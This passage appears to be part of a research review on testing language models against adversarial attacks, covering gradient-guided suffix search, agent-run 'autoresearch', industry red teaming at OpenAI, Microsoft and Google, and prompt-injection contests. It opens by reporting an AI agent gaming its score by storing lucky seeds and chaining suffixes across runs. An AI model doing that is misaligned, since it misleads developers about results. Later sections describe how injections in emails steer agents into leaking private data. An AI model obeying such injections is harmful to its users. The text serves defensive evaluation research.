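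First, the agent tried many random seeds, which determine the starting suffix, and wrote the luckiest ones into the program. This cut the loss to 0.60. It then started each new version from the suffix that the previous version had ended with. Each run stayed within the compute limit, but the suffix built on all the earlier runs, and the loss dropped to 0.03. These two tricks account for about half of the 189 versions.

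Panfilov and colleagues marked these versions and excluded them when choosing the best method. Testing on new targets also helps expose such tricks, because a stored suffix is of little use for a target it was not computed for. A developer who read only the score would have thought the attack far stronger than it was. Developers could also underestimate how strong attacks can be, because an agent that spends half its run on tricks may never find the attack that would break a defence.

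### Are gradient attacks unreliable after all?

The results from *Claudini* suggest that the optimiser was much of the problem with gradient attacks on text, which Nasr and colleagues had called brittle. GCG failed in about half of Chen and colleagues' tests of Meta-SecAlign-70B, which seemed to support that description, but a better optimiser in *Claudini*, still guided by gradients, had no failures on the same model. Carlini and colleagues had suspected that the optimiser was also to blame in earlier text attacks.

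Gradients also matter more with random targets than they did in earlier comparisons. RAILS, whose random swaps had worked about as well as GCG when the target was an agreeable opening, had an average loss of 13.0 here, against 4.4 for GCG. A model that gave every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 the same probability would have a loss of 11.9, so RAILS barely steered the output. One likely reason is that a chatbot already gives "Sure, here is" some probability and many random edits raise it a little, whereas hardly any edit makes ten unrelated tokens more likely. Using a gradient is not enough by itself, though, since GBDA and PEZ both use one and had average losses above 11.

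None of this shows how well gradient attacks would work against agents. Printing one word is an easy goal to define, and the attacker can compute the loss on it exactly. An attack meant to make an agent forward a private email has to keep working through several steps, in which the agent calls tools and reads new text that the attacker can't fully predict. The attacker also has to choose a target string that leads to the action. In the *AgentHijack* experiments with screenshots, most attacks that produced the attacker's text had no real effect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that an earlier evaluation of gradient attacks on agent defences used only single-turn interactions, and applies automated optimisation to longer tasks in AgentDojo.

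Nasr and colleagues' gradient-free search had already beaten Meta-SecAlign in such agent scenarios. The search and the agent-designed optimisers have therefore both defeated this defence, each on a task that suited it. Nobody has yet compared them on the same scenarios with the same budget.

### Autoresearch as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should have to withstand autoresearch, and that a developer's claims of robustness are not credible if the defence can't. There is a good practical case for this, because few developers can get an expert such as Carlini or Tramèr to attack their defences. Many university groups could afford to run the agents, which used subscriptions costing between 20 and 200 dollars and five data-centre graphics processors per run. An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes on average, so a hundred would take roughly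 32 hours.

However, the most striking result in *Claudini* does not test the proposal directly. The agents never worked on Meta-SecAlign, so it shows only what a stronger general-purpose optimiser can do. The runs against the safety classifier provide the evidence that agents can tailor an attack to a particular system, but that classifier is a single model that returns a verdict. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were in larger systems, with filters and tools around the model. An agent attacking one of those systems would first have to find something to measure and improve.

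*AutoDojo* (2026) offers some evidence on such systems, using automated attacks that adapt to the defence but write injected text rather than optimisers. It covers ten defences for agents. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacks got through four of those five, but not Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. A demanding automated test can therefore still reveal differences between defences. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies autoresearch itself to agents already in production.

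The proposed minimum is reasonable for a defence that claims to protect a model whose weights the attacker has, but too strict for one that claims only to stop outsiders limited to a chat window. A fairer test of the latter would give the loop only a customer's access. In either case, a pass would be much less informative than a defeat, because the agent might have got stuck, run out of experiments or raised its score without improving the attack.

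## How deployed systems are tested

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have each described how they test their products. They could compute gradients on their own models, but people or language models write most of the attacks in these accounts. Only Google reports trying GCG, and it dropped the method after early tests.

### Outside experts at OpenAI

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's work with outside testers, which began with the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI chooses testers to suit the product. For GPT-4 it wanted people who knew about the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias in pictures.

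Depending on the goal, testers get an early version of the model without safety measures, a version with some or all of them, or the finished product. They use it through an API, the product's regular interface, or a special page that collects their ratings. None of these gives them the weights, so they can't compute gradients. Ahmad and colleagues write that deeper access might help with other work, such as studying a model's internal processing, but they consider this access enough for red teaming.

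OpenAI uses manual testing, automated testing and mixtures of the two. Ahmad and colleagues define automated testing as having AI models or templates write the prompts, and they don't mention gradient attacks. Some of the findings they report would also have been hard to find with a gradient search. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A gradient search needs a target, and developers can't write one for a failure they haven't thought of.

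OpenAI also turns its testers' prompts into tests that it can easily repeat. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote many more prompts modelled on the testers' own, and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the system refused or rewrote them properly. These tests help OpenAI notice when an update brings back an old problem. But they are fixed, and as the twelve defences showed, a system can do well on fixed tests and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

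Ahmad and colleagues quote a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The definition covered harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse, but it didn't require white-box access or any particular kind of attack. The order left the details to guidelines that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write. Ahmad and colleagues add that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers find.

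### A hundred products at Microsoft

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and for evasion attacks on classifiers. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work, including "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

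They give three reasons. Gradient attacks take a lot of computation. They usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. And the model is only one part of a product, so the best attack often combines weaknesses in several parts. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to identify a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote all the injections by hand, and no gradient through the model would have revealed those functions.

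In another operation, a vision-language model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when Microsoft's testers put the same instructions in an image. Carlini and colleagues had also found images easier to attack than text, but they needed PGD to compute the pixels, while the testers only had to add words to an image.

Bullwinkel and colleagues support this lesson with examples but do not compare success rates, so it is hard to judge their claim that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods or better. The claim is most convincing for whole products. It is weaker for a bare model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers then have the access that gradient methods need and no surrounding software to get past.

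The team labels its findings with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The labels in its case studies, such as "LLM Jailbreak", describe what an attack does to the model, so a hand-written prompt and a GCG suffix could get the same label. Companies also use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Microsoft labels the picture attack a prompt injection, although the user carries it out, while Google treats a jailbreak as one type of direct prompt injection.

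### How Google attacked Gemini

Google DeepMind gives the most detailed account in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested versions of Gemini that could read and send email or edit a calendar. In a typical test, the user mentions a passport number early in a conversation and later asks for a summary of the latest email. That email comes from the attacker and contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls its email-sending function with the attacker's address and the correct passport number.

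The attacker doesn't know the number or what the user has said, so the same injected text has to work in many conversations. The researchers wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario, optimised the injection on some of them and tested it on others. If the attacker can see output probabilities, the loss is roughly:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(S_i \mid u_i, d_i, x)$$

Here x is the injected text, uᵢ is the user's side of conversation i, dᵢ is the private information in it, and Sᵢ is the event that Gemini sends dᵢ to the attacker. Shi and colleagues call this gray-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees only whether each attempt worked, and can minimise only the share that fail.

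The difference matters most at the start of a search. Suppose two injections fail in every conversation, but the first has a 0.001 probability of succeeding each time and the second has a 0.05 probability. A black-box attacker sees only the failures, so can't tell which injection is better. The loss above is 6.9 for the first and 3.0 for the second, so a gray-box attacker knows to improve the second.

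The researchers used three main attacks:

- **Actor-Critic** has one language model write injections and another suggest improvements, guided by Gemini's output probabilities.
- **Beam Search** starts with a plain instruction, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make success more likely. It also needs output probabilities.
- **TAP** is a version of the jailbreak method of the same name and needs only Gemini's replies.

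Beam Search serves the same purpose as GCG but doesn't use gradients. In early tests, Shi and colleagues found it more efficient than GCG at producing injections that worked across different prompts, so they stopped testing GCG. Lack of access does not explain the choice, since Google had the weights. Their result is consistent with Nurlanov and colleagues' finding that random token swaps can do about as well as GCG's. But Shi and colleagues' comparison was preliminary, and Panfilov and colleagues have since shown that better gradient-guided optimisers can succeed where GCG often fails.

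TAP originally used a judge that scores how harmful a reply is. That did not work for prompt injections, because Gemini either sends the private information or it doesn't. The researchers replaced the judge's score with edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reply into the desired one. If the desired reply is "send 4471", the reply "send XXXX" is four edits away and "Sorry, no" is nine. Both replies fail, but the first suggests that the injection is nearly right.

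In every scenario, at least one of the three attacks on undefended Gemini 2.0 succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful injection cost less than ten dollars to compute. Password reset codes were harder to steal than passport numbers, probably because the codes averaged 65 characters and the model had to copy every character correctly.

The researchers then tried eight defences. As in the twelve-defence study, attacks designed against a defence usually matched or beat the unadapted attack, doing so in 16 of 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor guidance without making the model safer, much like the image defences that hid their gradients. A tester should therefore also try attacks computed on the undefended model.

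### Training Gemini against the attacks

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, each paired with a reply that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. The training included attacks through the email function but not the calendar function. The table gives the success rate of each attack's best injection when the model had no other defence.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
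|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in percentage points, with the mean success rate falling from 89% to 42% and Beam Search falling most. If Google had tested the calendar function only with this token search, Gemini 2.5 would have looked completely robust, but TAP's fluent text succeeded almost every time. R2D2 had the same weakness after training on GCG. The researchers suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability also made it more responsive to attacks in ordinary language.

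Testing a new model with attacks built for an older one was just as misleading. A set of 1,799 prompts with injections computed on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run no further tests.

One of the most effective external defences was a simple warning, placed after the outside text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, TAP attacks in the calendar scenario had a success rate of 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection came from the warning, although Shi and colleagues present the result as a case for combining defences. The warning would get in the way of a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent, and the researchers think it may work less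 well against attacks that need several steps.

All these tests used the core model. Google's public products had further safeguards around it, and Google has since released newer models.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Microsoft's lesson about gradients draws on an argument that predates GCG. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) questioned whether academic attacks resemble what criminals do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any involved adversarial examples or gradients.

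The researchers also studied a phishing detector that a security company used. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller sample that the researchers examined closely, the attackers had used old tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and using knowledge of the subject is often easier than computing an attack. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams relied only on what they knew about phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively. Real systems also have several layers. In Facebook's spam filter, early layers block attacks that send many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning model at the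 bottom.

This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that computed ones are absent. The phishing pages came from those the detector had classified with low confidence. A well-optimised page would be classified as harmless with high confidence, so the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for a 2023 talk about the paper that they cannot prove their claim yet.

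*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see these detectors' gradients or easily query them, and network traffic can't take arbitrary values as pixels can. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit there. That may be right for a hidden detector, but the reasoning is less convincing for language models.

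Anyone can download the weights of many capable language models, and some companies build products on these models. An attacker who knows which model a product uses can compute gradients on their own hardware. Attacks computed on one model also sometimes work on another, but not reliably.

Second, outsiders may be able to learn more about a closed model than its owner intends. Shi and colleagues consider gray-box attacks realistic because outsiders can often approximate a model's loss. They cite a 2025 paper by Labunets and colleagues on misusing a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model on their own data. In principle, such a service can leak enough information about the loss to guide a search for prompt injections, even though customers never see the weights or gradients.

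Third, an attacker may be able to find without gradients a weakness that a developer found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a GCG-style attack to malware detection and also considers an attacker who follows almost the same procedure without computing gradients, picking changes at random and keeping the best. Random search takes more tries in some settings, so gradients can save the developer time.

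Attackers have little reason to compute gradients while a hand-written prompt works. If developers block the simple attacks, those that take more effort become more attractive. A developer who wants to know what would happen then has to test such attacks before criminals use them, and has the model weights needed to compute the gradients.

### People and scripts on Crucible

Most attackers who automate their attacks don't use gradients. Crucible, a public site run by the company Dreadnode, sets puzzles in which users try to make a chatbot reveal a secret or misuse a tool. Users can type messages in a chat window or write a program to send them. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts, all of them black-box, made by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

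The researchers classified each session as manual or automated based on its message count, timing and content, partly using language models. They then checked whether each user eventually solved each puzzle. The number of manual cases below comes from their figures for each puzzle.

| Approach | Users' attempts at a puzzle, counted once per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
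| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

The cases with any automation had a combined success rate of 69.5%. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation significantly outperforms manual work, but automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones 8.0, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. About 2% of all messages succeeded. If every message had an independent 2% chance, there would be at least one success in about 15% of eight-message sessions and in almost all 472-message sessions.

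The way the researchers classified sessions adds to the problem. Their first rule labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who lost interest after three messages counted as a manual failure. Users who write programs are probably also more skilled and determined than the rest. The data show that persistence helps, but not how much better the same person would have done with a script.

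In one puzzle, a chatbot guarded a table in a database, and a program sent 614 variations of a request before one with a misspelt table name extracted the contents. Few people would have continued that long. In another, a person got a secret in 12 messages by asking for it as the answer to a riddle. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated ones 11.6, though people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

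Automation did not help everywhere. On the hardest puzzle, which drew 55,201 attempts, 6% of users with scripts succeeded and 4% of the others.

In the twelve-defence study, by contrast, people did better than an automated search, probably because the study counted hundreds of contestants as a single attacker. Crucible counted each person's result separately, and scripts let some people make far more attempts than others. A large group brings many different ideas, and a program can help one person with a good idea by trying every version of it. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with scripts, although users who mixed the two approaches did worse than those who only used scripts. The mixed group may have turned to scripts because they had already failed to solve the puzzle by hand.

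### A contest on thirteen models

The largest of these data sets on agents comes from a contest run by the company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and most have successors.

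The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through screenshots. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and an injected message has to make the agent mark an important deadline as read. The attack also had to stay hidden, which earlier benchmarks had not required. This matters because users often read only the agent's final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the final reply revealed the attack.

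Contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than most real attackers would know. The organisers had replaced the models' names, so contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. This made it hard to use gradients against the open-weight models, because contestants couldn't tell which weights to download.

Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest and Opus 4.5 in 13. The rates count every trial message as an attempt, although contestants submitted only a quarter of them for judging. For a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day, whether a working attack exists matters more than how many drafts it took to write.

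Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound because contestants knew so much about their targets. That is reasonable for an attacker of similar skill who knows less, but the bound doesn't apply to a more determined attacker. Successes were still rising roughly in proportion to attempts when the contest ended.

A few people had a large effect on the results. One contestant wrote a group of 63 attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation and offered it a fake control panel. With small changes in wording, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who hires a small red team might easily miss the person who would think of such an attack.

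The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. This suggests that attacks developed on an open model may rarely work on a robust commercial one, although people wrote these attacks and a computed suffix might transfer differently. The figures for Opus 4.5 are based on 44 attacks. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked elsewhere, which would make transfer look stronger than it is.

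More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Shi and colleagues had likewise seen Gemini become much more capable without a similar gain in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more. The comparison between models is imperfect, though, because most ran without step-by-step reasoning and three ran with it.

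Gray Swan has since repeated the contest with new scenarios. It held five more rounds between the start of 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty that pays people for successful prompt injections against production agents, including the software that companies build around their models. This is closer to the whole-system testing that Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend, because an attack on the model also has to get past everything else in the product.
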